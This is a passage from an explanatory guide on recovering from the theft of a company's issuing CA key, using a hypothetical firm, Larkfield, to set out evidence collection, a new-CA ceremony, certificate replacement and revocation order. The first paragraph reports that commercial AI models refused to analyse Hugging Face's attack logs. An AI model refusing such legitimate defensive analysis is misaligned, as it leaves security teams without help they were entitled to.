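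The copies of memory and disks made in the second step may contain the stolen key and other secrets, so they need as much protection as the originals. Hugging Face recommends having a capable AI model ready to run on a company's own machines, because commercial models refused to analyse its attack logs. Larkfield could use one to find out which machines the intruder reached. If this is still unclear after six hours, Larkfield should spend longer on this step or rebuild more machines than seems necessary.

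At the ceremony, the cardholders certify the new issuing CA and sign a revocation list that names the old one. Larkfield holds this list back until the new certificates are in place. If a forged certificate turns up before then, Larkfield should publish the list at once and accept the disruption. Before the ceremony, it can still configure its most important servers to reject the old CA, which doesn't require the root key.

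Replacing 1,200 certificates in 12 hours means 100 an hour, so the process has to be automatic. The system must not accept an old certificate as proof of a machine's identity, or the thief could exchange a forged certificate for a genuine new one. Each machine should prove its identity with a TPM key that Larkfield recorded earlier, or a member of staff should bring the machine in. If 60 laptops are switched off that day, their users will have to complete the same check later.

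Publishing the revocation isn't enough if some programs never read the revocation list. Larkfield should therefore remove the old CA from every machine's settings, then test that every service rejects a login with an old certificate.

A public CA would follow much the same order but would have up to seven days to revoke the certificate. It would tell browser makers in the first hours so they could block the old CA themselves. All its customers would need new certificates.

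#### What goes wrong in a different order

If Larkfield revokes first, all 1,200 machines lose access at nine in the morning, including those the engineers need for the repair. New certificates would arrive evenly between hours 12 and 24, so machines would be cut off for 18 hours on average.

Creating the new key before removing the intruder is worse, because Larkfield may stop looking while the intruder takes the new key too. OpenAI's second replacement shows how soon a new key can be exposed, although that exposure resulted from a separate attack.

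If engineers rebuild the servers before copying the evidence, they may miss some of the ways the thief got in. They also lose the records that might show which certificates the thief made. Switching off the CA's server too early can also destroy evidence, because anything held only in memory is lost.

Collecting evidence before the freeze gives the thief another two hours to use forged certificates, which is a long time for an AI agent.

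After Heartbleed, many owners replaced their certificates without revoking the old ones. If Larkfield did the same with its issuing CA's certificate, the thief could make certificates for the office network until the old CA certificate expired, which could take years.
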